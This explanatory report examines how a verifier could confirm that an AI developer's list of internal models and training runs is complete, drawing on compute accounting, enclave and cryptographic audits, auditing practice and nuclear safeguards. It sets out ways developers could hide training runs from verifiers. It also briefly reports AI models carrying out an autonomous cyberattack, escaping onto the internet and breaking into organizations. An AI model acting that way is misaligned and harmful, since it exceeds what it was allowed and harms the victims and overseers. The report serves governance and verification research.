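# Verifying that an AI developer has disclosed all of its internal models and training runs

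## What does it mean to check that a list of AI models is complete?

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and use models that they have not released to the public. Outsiders usually learn of these internal models when the developer discloses them, and sometimes when one of them causes trouble. Checking that a developer's list of internal models is complete means establishing that it omits no models and none of the training runs that produced them.

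Completeness matters for any agreement to slow AI development, because a developer could evade a limit on training new models by training one and leaving it off the list. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing the automation of AI research. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a newsletter issue, says that companies and countries would need a way to verify that all the others were keeping to such an agreement.

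### Models, training runs and chips

A large AI model consists of a very long series of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them to an input. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. A training run is any computation that produces or changes weights. This includes the first long pass over text and the later stages of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successes.

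During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that staff can load and use, so one run can produce dozens of models. Using a model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference.

Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Developers wire thousands of these chips into clusters, which they house in data centres. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Suppose a chip has a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations a second and a utilization of 40%, meaning that 40% of that peak goes into operations the model needs. Ten thousand such chips running for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^25 useful FLOP and use 21.6 million chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour.

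The finished model, by contrast, is small enough to carry in a pocket. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. Such a file is much easier to overlook than ten thousand chips, and nobody could search a company for it and be confident of having looked everywhere.

### How far internal models run ahead

Some gap between internal and released models is unavoidable, because engineers need time to turn a trained model into a product. They teach it to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, estimated in *Under the Radar* (2026) that as of early 2026 the undisclosed models at top companies were about two months ahead of the public ones. Its example is o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later. The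 public knew about o3 during those months, so the example shows a delay in release more than secrecy. The two-month estimate also comes from a group that is arguing for stricter disclosure.

OpenAI's mathematical results give firmer dates. On 1 August 2026, the company published results from an internal version of Astra, its "next major model", in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It began training another internal model on 28 August, as it later disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Within about five days, agents were using the new model to work on famous open problems, and on 5 September they solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) three days later. In a post of the same title (2026),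 the programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's account, in which GPT-6 Astra appears as a separate model that helped put the proof into computer-checkable form.

The largest release came on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI announced the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), 39 days after the August training run began, and wrote that it was still working to release the model that produced the manuscripts. The announcement doesn't name the model, and readers can identify it only from a link to the Navier–Stokes page.

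*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, gives similar evidence from more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. These sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. The mathematical proofs are better evidence of how powerful the unreleased models are, because anyone can check them.

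Developers also use internal models daily. Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff relied heavily on an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release the model (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that earlier tests had not captured.

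It is also unclear how many such models exist. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report refers to only two, Model 1 and Model 2. But Anthropic told Axios that it trains "many different exploratory versions" that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of these. Outsiders also can't always tell whether two mentions refer to the same model. In August, Gizmodo asked OpenAI how a model that OpenAI's chief executive was reportedly showing to officials in Washington related to an unnamed one in a company blog post, but OpenAI did not reply.

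The gap between internal and released models may well widen. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that as progress speeds up, the same release delay in months will mean a larger difference in ability. The delay may also grow, since the safeguards, interfaces and legal review needed for a release slow down a company that is racing to have its models build their successors. This is a forecast based on incentives, but the incentives are easy to recognize.

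### Accuracy and completeness

Each of these disclosures establishes that some model exists, but not whether there are others. A declaration is whatever the developer reports about its models, training runs and computing equipment. It is accurate if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing that should be in it is missing. For a list of models, let D be the set of models on the list and M the set of models that exist and ought to be on it. The list is accurate if every member of D is in M and matches its description, so even an empty list is accurate. It is complete if every member of M is in D.

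Accuracy and completeness call for different kinds of evidence. A verifier (a regulator, an outside evaluator or another state) can test accuracy by examining randomly chosen entries from the list. It cannot test completeness this way, because it has no list of the missing models to sample from. A single fact may reveal a missing model. On 16 July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack, including one more powerful than any it had released. But a period without such incidents, however long, does not show that a company's list is complete.

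Financial auditors face the same difficulty when they look for payments that a firm has left out of its books. Rereading the books won't reveal those payments, so auditors check whether the recorded payments add up to a total from another source, such as a bank statement. For AI models, the most promising total is the amount of computing a developer's chips have done, because every training run uses chips. If a verifier knows that amount and the declared work accounts for all of it, there was no computing left over for another large run.

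Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND. They prefer chips to other resources because electricity has too many other uses, while algorithms and stored data take up too little physical space.

However, counting chips instead of models can miss small training runs. Baker and colleagues confine themselves to "large-scale" computing, by which they mean roughly what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. Verification methods that depend on sampling and estimates may be unable to tell a small violation from statistical noise. A verifier could therefore hope to establish only that no undeclared model took more than a certain amount of computing to make. A small fine-tuning run on an existing model could fall well below that threshold and still change what the model does.

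### Four checks and the weakest link

Baker and colleagues start from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. Owners and users of large clusters declare their equipment and how they use it, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The verifier then carries out four checks.

| Check | What the verifier confirms | A way to fail it |
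|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are reported accurately | Models and outputs came from the computations that the developer describes | The developer passes off a training run as inference for customers |
| Declared uses follow the rules | The declared models, data and code have the required properties | The developer truthfully declares a model that lacks a required approval |
| Known clusters have no undeclared uses | Declared work accounts for the computing on every cluster known to the verifier | The developer trains an extra model on a declared cluster |
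| No clusters are hidden | No large set of chips is missing from the declaration | The developer trains a model in a building that nobody reported |

If all four hold, no large-scale computing broke the rules. In practice, the verifier reaches each conclusion with some degree of confidence and has to decide how much is enough. Baker and colleagues mention 90% as a possible standard.

The last two checks concern completeness directly, but they depend on accurate reporting. Suppose a developer uses 15 million chip-hours on a training run and reports 25 million. It could use the other 10 million on an undisclosed run, and the totals would still match. The check on rules matters less here, since a model must be on the list before anyone can ask whether it complies.

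A developer that wants to hide a run needs to defeat only one of these checks, and will choose the one most likely to fail. Suppose a verifier would catch a falsely described training run 95% of the time, an unrecorded run on a known cluster 90% of the time and a run on a hidden cluster 30% of the time. A developer that knows these odds will use a hidden cluster, so the verifier has a 30% chance of catching it, and improving detection on known clusters from 90% to 99% would not change that.

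Baker and colleagues note two limits to this rule. First, a hidden cluster is expensive to build, and a developer might accept a higher risk of detection to avoid the cost. Second, the developer might split the violation between clusters. If a rule covers training runs above 20 million chip-hours, the developer could use 12 million from a known cluster and 12 million from a hidden one, and stay under the threshold in both places. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check lower than the one in the rule, for example at half, or 10 million chip-hours in this case.

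### Why a model might be missing, and who is checking

The weakest-link rule describes an opponent who plans ahead. Models can drop off a list for more ordinary reasons.

One is oversight, since large companies do not always know what is happening on their own computers. According to the Center for AI Safety, the OpenAI models behind the July attack were loose on the internet for several days before the company realized. When Anthropic then searched its records, it found that Claude models had broken into three organizations, in incidents going back to April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted eleven months. None of these cases concerned a model missing from a list, but a company that can overlook such things can also overlook a fine-tuning run that one team started and abandoned. Accidental omissions are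 not aimed at the weakest check. If they fell evenly across the three checks in the example above, the verifier would catch about 72% of them, compared with 30% of the planner's omissions.

A list can also be incomplete because the developer reads the rules narrowly and knowingly leaves a model out. The America First Policy Institute warns that a company could alter a model slightly, or argue that it does not intend to release that version, to stay outside a framework such as the June 2026 executive order on AI, whose voluntary testing applies to models planned for release. Better measurement would not solve this problem, because the developer and whoever checks the list may agree on every fact. Solving it requires a clearer definition of what belongs on the list.

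Deliberate concealment is the hardest case, and Baker and colleagues design their checks for it. A developer that is hiding a model will also falsify the records that would have exposed an honest mistake, so the verifier needs evidence the developer does not control.

Some verifiers can get more of that evidence than others. A domestic regulator with legal powers can demand documents, question employees and punish false statements, and it may be able to place evaluators inside the company. For many purposes, it can make up for a weak technical check by questioning people for whom lying would be a crime. A rival state has none of these powers. The developer's government may be helping to hide the model, and the developer will not let the rival state see weights or code that it could copy. The rival state has to rely on its own intelligence services and on whatever measurements the two sides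 have agreed to. However, an agreement can discourage obstruction. Baker and colleagues point out that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, inspectors may presume that a party that refuses to cooperate has committed a violation.

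## Why can an audit of the models a developer submits not show that none are missing?

In most outside checks on AI models, a developer hands over a model, and an evaluator tests it for dangerous abilities or other properties and reports the result. Engineers have recently made such audits much harder to falsify, so neither side has to trust the other much. This would matter to a rival state, which cannot question the developer's staff or inspect the model's weights. But the developer still chooses which models to submit, so these audits cannot show whether it has others.

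### Testing a model without seeing it

An ordinary audit puts one side at risk. If the evaluator sends test questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read them, and later models may be trained on them. If the developer sends its weights to the evaluator, it may lose its most valuable property. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid both risks using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read.

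The enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also generates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that removed and inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

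Encryption keeps the contents private, but the two sides also need to know what the enclave will do with them. For this they use attestation, a report, digitally signed by the hardware, of what software it ran. Attestation relies on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string. Nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same string. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software, from the firmware to the application, hashes the next before passing control to it, and the chip signs the resulting hashes. Each user sends the enclave a fresh random number, which the signed report must contain, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The user then compares the hashes in the report with those of the software they expect, which they (or someone they trust) can compute by compiling the published source code and hashing the result.

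To begin an audit, the developer chooses which model to make available, and the evaluator prepares questions and scoring code. One of them rents the enclave, and both check its attestation. Each uploads its confidential files over an encrypted connection and reviews the other's code. Either side may redact parts of its code if an automatic check shows that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

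### What the pilots certified

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, piloted a model evaluation in a secure enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Anthropic and the institute had both approved the test code, and the chip's signature covered the firmware, the virtual machine and the application. The pilot therefore certified that the approved code ran in a genuine enclave on the files the two sides had loaded, but it certified nothing about Anthropic's models because it used none of them.

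The first test with real secrets on both sides came two years later, on Google DeepMind's Gemini Flash Lite model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it on 27 August 2026. Customers can use this model, but Google keeps the weights secret. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with questions that no model had ever processed, from a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers. The US standards agency NIST has also begun working with OpenMined on private evaluations,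 and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the 2026 pilot had gaps. Rewriting all of Gemini's proprietary code with open libraries would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, because the build process requires private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so Google supplied the model, the cloud and part of the check. The scheme's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding. Later versions may close these gaps.

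In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the evaluator also relies on Google's claim that the model uploaded to the enclave is the one customers use. The chip signs a hash of the software, and the weights are uploaded afterwards.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by hashing the weights as well. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to one result, and publishes it in a public log. A customer who later receives an answer from the model can get a second signed statement that the answer came from weights with the logged hash. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on an Amazon enclave without an AI chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip, mostly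 because it lacked such a chip. Google's pilot used an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with a built-in enclave, and Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for it.

The certificate shows that the file with this hash got this score on this test, as long as the hardware is sound. Schnabl and colleagues note that researchers have broken enclaves before. Their design still requires everyone to trust the hardware's vendor.

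### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof can replace the hardware. The developer first publishes a hash of its weights and keeps the weights secret. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the developer cannot later switch to other weights without changing the hash. The developer then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation produced a particular result without revealing the secret inputs.

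South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply this to test scores. Their software translates the model's arithmetic into a very large system of equations. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the usual way, and then generates a proof for each answer that the equations hold for that question, that answer and some secret weights with the published hash. A final proof can combine these into an overall score. Write W for the weights, H for the hash function, h for the published hash and s for the score. The developer has then proved this statement:

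*There exist weights W such that H(W) = h and the model with weights W scores s on the test.*

South and colleagues state explicitly that the public learns that such a model exists. Completeness instead requires that H(W) be on the list for *every* set of weights W that the developer holds and ought to declare. Even a thousand proofs that particular models exist would not prove that there are no others.

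Proofs about submitted models are getting faster, but faster proofs still would not show that no models are missing. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single step of a toy language model with 250,000 weights. In tests for *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system called zkLLM took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) said that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs would probably have to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them at scale. By November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) could prove what a model with 32 billion weights did with 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about 6 cents. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would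 reveal a secret model's weights. But Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that keeps the weights hidden and works on a model with 400 billion of them.

In Solberg's comparison of FlashProve and Sable, FlashProve accepts a reply that the server has cut short, because every token in it is correct. Sable detects the omission because its proof also covers the rule that determines when a reply has to end. An audit of submitted models cannot detect a missing model in this way, because no comparable rule determines how many models a company has to have.

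### Five models, three submissions

Suppose a developer has trained five models, A to E, and submits A, B and C, publishing a hash of each. The evaluator tests all three in an enclave, the chip signs the results, and the public log gains three entries. The developer adds zero-knowledge proofs of the scores. All the signatures and proofs are valid, and all three models pass.

Suppose a second developer has trained only A, B and C, and submits them all. The evaluator gets the same evidence from both developers: three hashes, three scores and three sets of signatures. Nobody can tell from it which developer has two more models.

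Deeper access to the submitted models doesn't show that none are missing. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for evaluators, from sending questions to a model up to full access to its internals and comprehensive information about it. More access lets an evaluator test model A better. It might also reveal another model. For example, if A's training records mention data that model D generated, the evaluator can ask about D. But this works only if the developer left D in the records.

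Letting developers choose what to submit also makes good results easier to get. Suppose each of the five models has an independent 80% chance of passing. A developer that submits all five gets a clean result only 33% of the time. A developer that tests them privately and submits three that pass can get one 94% of the time, because it needs only three passes out of five. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and others, which reported that one leading company tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote on answers, and then published the best variant's real score.

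The customer check in *Attestable Audits* helps if customers insist on a signed statement with every answer. A developer then can't sell them access to model D without their noticing, because D's hash is not in the log. Internal models escape this check because the people using them work for the developer.

Baker and colleagues therefore use evaluations to verify that declared models follow the rules, and other methods to find undeclared computing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists verifiable audits and the verification of computing workloads as separate unsolved problems.

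### Why a larger sample doesn't help

A verifier with too many records to read can check a random sample. Let p be the share of entries on a list that are false, and let k be the number of entries the verifier picks. Each pick misses the false entries with probability 1 − p, so all k picks miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The verifier therefore finds at least one false entry with probability

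1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give an example in which checking 3,200 samples has about a 96% chance of detecting a misreporting rate of 0.1%. The formula for this probability doesn't include the length of the list, so 3,200 samples work about as well for a hundred million entries as for a hundred thousand. It assumes that the verifier recognizes every false entry it picks. If the verifier recognizes only half of them, the probability falls to about 80%.

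A developer might run 100,000 computing jobs, 100 of them for a secret training run. If it logs those 100 jobs as work for customers, 0.1% of the log is false, and 3,200 samples will probably expose it. If it deletes them instead, the 99,900 remaining entries are all true. The false share p is then 0, so the chance of detection is 1 − 1^k = 0 for any number of samples k, and even a verifier who read the entire log would find nothing wrong. Strict sampling even gives the developer a reason to delete entries, since a false entry is riskier than a missing one.

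Rules on training data have the same problem. California and the European Union both require developers to publish summaries of the data they train on. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a developer used the data it disclosed (precision) and whether it disclosed all the data it used (recall). Researchers have methods for testing whether a model was trained on a particular book, and can use them to catch a developer that left that book out of its summary. But they have to know which book to test for. Shen and colleagues consider it very difficult to verify that a developer has reported everything when researchers don't know what to test for.

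Sampling can help find omissions when the verifier samples from records the developer didn't supply. Cankaya and colleagues apply their formula to records from network taps, which are devices on a data centre's cables that record its traffic in a form the operator can't alter afterwards. The verifier picks some of these records and asks the developer to explain each one. If the developer left a job out of its own log, the job's traffic may still be in the tap records, and the developer will have to explain it if the verifier picks it.

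### How financial auditors look for missing debts

Auditing standards distinguish between existence (the things in the accounts are real) and completeness (nothing that belongs in the accounts is missing), and auditors have long tested the two in opposite directions. To test existence, an auditor starts with the books. If they list 400 engines in a warehouse, the auditor picks some of those entries and goes to see the engines. To test completeness, the auditor starts in the warehouse, picks engines from the floor and looks for each one in the books. Only the second test can reveal an engine that has no entry.

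Companies have more reason to hide debts than engines, and an auditor can't find a debt by inspecting a warehouse. Auditors therefore do a "search for unrecorded liabilities". If a company closes its books on 31 December, the auditor takes the payments that left its bank account in January and February and finds the invoice and delivery note for each. If the company paid $400,000 on 20 January for steel that arrived on 12 December, it already owed the money at the end of the year, and the debt should be in the December accounts. The auditor also looks for delivery notes with no matching invoice, and may ask regular suppliers in writing what the company owes them, including suppliers with no debt recorded in the books.

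This works because suppliers want to be paid, so they keep their own records and eventually send a bill. The search is weaker when the other party has agreed to stay quiet, or when the bill arrives long after the audit. It also covers only the accounts and warehouses that the auditor knows about.

Nobody sends a bill for an undeclared model. To start from evidence that a model exists and check whether the developer declared it, a verifier needs some other trace of the model's creation, in a record that the developer did not write or cannot change.

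### How nuclear inspectors came to look for undeclared material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned from monitoring plutonium and uranium that checking what has been declared cannot show that nothing is missing. Under its standard agreement, introduced in the early 1970s, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration at the places where the state says the material is. The agreement in principle covered all nuclear material in the country, but inspectors spent nearly all their effort on what the state had declared.

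The basic tool is a balance for each plant over a period of time:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 300 kg left. If inspectors measure 260 kg, the MUF is 40 kg, enough for several bombs.

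A shortfall may also have an innocent cause, since plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and every measurement is slightly off. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA works with a standard error of about 1% of the material passing through, or 80 kg in this example. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing a theft, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the theft has to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or roughly 260 kg. The IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for one weapon. In 2003, Japanese officials reported that a plant at Tokai had come up 206 kg short over 25 years. They later attributed most of the shortfall to waste, radioactive decay and earlier overestimates, but 59 kg remained unexplained. Because of these errors, the IAEA supplements the annual balance with seals, cameras and more frequent measurements.

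A balance also covers only the plants that inspectors know about. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site that the IAEA had been visiting for years to check the declared fuel, but the secret work was in other buildings.

In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors could test the declaration itself against physical evidence. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples from the equipment. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio between the two shows roughly how long ago the separation took place. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions over several years. Satellite images also showed what looked like undeclared waste sites. In February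 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two of them. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In 1995 the IAEA's governing board confirmed that inspectors should verify that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. The Model Additional Protocol followed in 1997, and more than 140 states have since brought a protocol based on it into force. Besides nuclear material, a state that accepts one must report its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, its factories for centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site, among other things. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site, and can take swabs to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. A secret enrichment plant would need ore, centrifuges and people, and each gives inspectors another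 chance to notice an inconsistency.

### How far computing resembles nuclear material

Large training runs have some of the features that make nuclear inspection possible. They need thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and buildings with a lot of power and cooling. Compute accounting would compare a developer's total computing with its declared work. The difference would play the same role as MUF and would have its own measurement error. Records of chip production and sales could help inspectors search for hidden data centres, much as reports on centrifuge parts help them search for hidden enrichment plants.

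Removing a kilogram of plutonium from a plant leaves the plant with a kilogram less, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A verifier can therefore balance the accounts for the computing used to make models, but not for the models themselves. A verifier who misses a training run also can't expect to contain the resulting model afterwards, because the developer may have stored copies anywhere.

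Past computing is also harder to measure than stored plutonium. Inspectors who doubt a plutonium measurement can usually repeat it a month later, and North Korea's plutonium contained evidence of its own age. A chip that spent March training a secret model looks the same in April as one that sat idle, unless someone arranged in advance for it to record its use. Verification therefore has to be in place before the training run starts, and if there is a gap of a few months, inspectors might never learn what the chips did during it.

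The largest difference is that chips have so many legitimate uses. Cankaya and colleagues consider computing power much more dual-use than fissile material, or even DNA synthesis machines. Few organizations have an innocent reason to own 10 kg of separated plutonium, so inspectors who find an undeclared stock know that something is wrong, but inspectors who find 10,000 AI chips may have found an ordinary cloud business. They have to find out what the chips were doing, which may involve trade secrets and customers' private data. Enclaves could help with this. Once an outside record had established how much work there was to explain, a developer could let a sealed facility examine its declared work without showing the verifier the details.

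Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much missing material they must be able to detect. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is based on the physics of a bomb and has stayed the same for decades. AI has no comparable quantity, because developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability as training methods improve. A verifier would have to choose a threshold and keep lowering it, and the smaller secret training runs it then had to detect would be easier to mistake for measurement error.

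## Which models and training runs would have to be on the list?

Suppose a developer trains a large model for 90 days, saving a checkpoint every six hours. It also fine-tunes the final checkpoint in 40 different ways, abandons a second large run after a month, and does 2,000 small experiments. The developer may have only one model to declare if the list covers just the models it plans to release, but it has more than 2,500 if the list covers every saved set of weights, including 360 from the first run.

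Which models and training runs belong on the list depends on a rule that sets a unit (what counts as one model or one run) and a threshold (how large or capable it has to be). A list with one entry could be complete under one rule and omit most of what another requires. A developer can therefore make an incomplete list complete without adding an entry, if it persuades the people who write the rule to require fewer models.

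### What counts as one model?

It makes sense to list the training run and note under it each checkpoint that anyone used for more than monitoring the run. Separate entries for all 360 checkpoints would be unnecessary, since most differ very little from the one before, but an entry for only the last would omit the one from day 60, which staff may be using.

The abandoned run also used chip-hours and left usable weights. If developers could leave failed runs off the list, a verifier who compared total computing with declared work would find a gap even at honest companies, and a dishonest developer could hide a secret run in that gap.

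A size threshold would keep the small experiments off the list, but it invites developers to split their runs. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could train a model for 9 × 10^24 FLOP, save it, and start a "new" run of the same size from the saved weights. Neither run reaches the threshold, although the final model took 1.8 × 10^25. The threshold therefore has to apply to everything that went into a model. Let A(m) be the set of all runs that contributed to model m, and let c(r) be the computing used in run r. The number to compare with the threshold is

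C(m) = the sum of c(r) over every run r in A(m),

where each run counts once, even if it contributed in more than one way.

This formula counts the computing used to train the original model toward each fine-tuned variant, so all 40 variants of a large model are above the threshold too. Many of them will be nearly identical. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note that two such models will often, but not always, behave alike. They suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or whole families of models instead of single models, but they don't work out the details. A list could have one entry per family with the variants underneath. However, a copy trained to stop refusing dangerous requests could then get only a single line, like each of the 39 harmless variants. The rule would have to specify which changes require a separate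 entry.

Engineers can also make a new model by averaging the weights of two variants, which sometimes combines the skills of both. For a model with a trillion weights, this takes about two trillion operations. The example run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of the report took about 15 trillion times as many, so no threshold applied to the merging step alone would catch a merged model. C(m) would, because it includes the computing used to make both variants.

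Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is harder to handle. The student may start from fresh weights, so a rule that only follows copies of weights would miss the connection. Suppose the student took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the teacher took 2 × 10^26. The student is then well above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP if A(m) includes the teacher's training, and well below it otherwise. A(m) should probably include it, since the student may owe much of its ability to the teacher. But when the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer doesn't know how much compute the teacher took.

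Continuous reinforcement learning has no natural unit to list. The weights change with every update, staff may use a version the day after it is produced, and the training need not have a planned end. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and then resumed most of it with a new monitoring system in place. A developer could reasonably count the training before and after such a pause as one run or two. An arbitrary rule would work better here than a subtle one. For example, the developer could add an entry each time the training has used another million chip-hours, and each time staff outside the training team get a new version.

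### Counting the computing behind a model

A rule with a computing threshold gives developers a reason to understate how much computing their models used. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting both the computing and the money spent on a model.

| Principle | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Count everything the project used | Stops a developer from leaving out discarded runs, data generation or the training of a teacher model |
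| Leave out open resources that others made | Keeps the count practical, since nobody can reliably find out what a downloaded model took to train |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Avoids penalizing developers for safety testing or for training a model to refuse criminal requests |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Lets a developer count, for example, its queries to another company's model |
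| Require itemized reports that an auditor can check | Stops a developer from hiding ordinary development under an exemption or a convenient estimate |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and computing | Stops a developer from staying under a single threshold by swapping machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes computing, for human-written data, or the reverse |
| Update the thresholds regularly | Stops capable models from slipping under an old threshold as methods improve |

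Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a misleading count. Its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported direct training costs of under $6 million. Casper and colleagues object that DeepSeek had distilled part of V3's ability from a stronger model, R1, and left R1's training out of the total. DeepSeek later reported that the reinforcement learning behind R1 cost only $294,000, on top of a base model that R1 shared with V3. The earlier research and trial runs, which DeepSeek openly excluded from its V3 figure, may therefore have been the larger omission. The first principle would count those as well.

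The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, recommended in 2024 that developers exclude discarded branches and repeated computations. Casper and colleagues argue that this would let companies hide substantial parts of their work from regulators.

Exemptions can create loopholes. If open models are exempt, a developer could publish its half-finished base model, download it again and count only the training it did afterwards. Casper and colleagues would close this loophole by counting any model the developer released in, say, the previous six months, and by treating companies in a formal partnership as one developer.

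These principles determine whether a model reaches a threshold. A list that a verifier can compare with the computing on a developer's chips has to cover more, because a chip-hour spent on safety training looks the same from outside as any other. A developer could leave safety training out of C(m) but would still have to declare the chip-hours.

### What present rules require

Four sets of rules are relevant to internal models at the leading developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has the AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. The fourth is the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*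 (2026).

| Rule | Which models | What developers report about internal models | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning; the main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
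| RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Plans and risk reports on internal use | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and code | Above 10^25 operations, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk" | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it; under the code, also how they manage risks from internal use | The European Commission's AI Office |
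| Executive Order 14409 | Above a threshold on a classified test of cyber abilities | Whatever they volunteer | The National Security Agency and other federal agencies |

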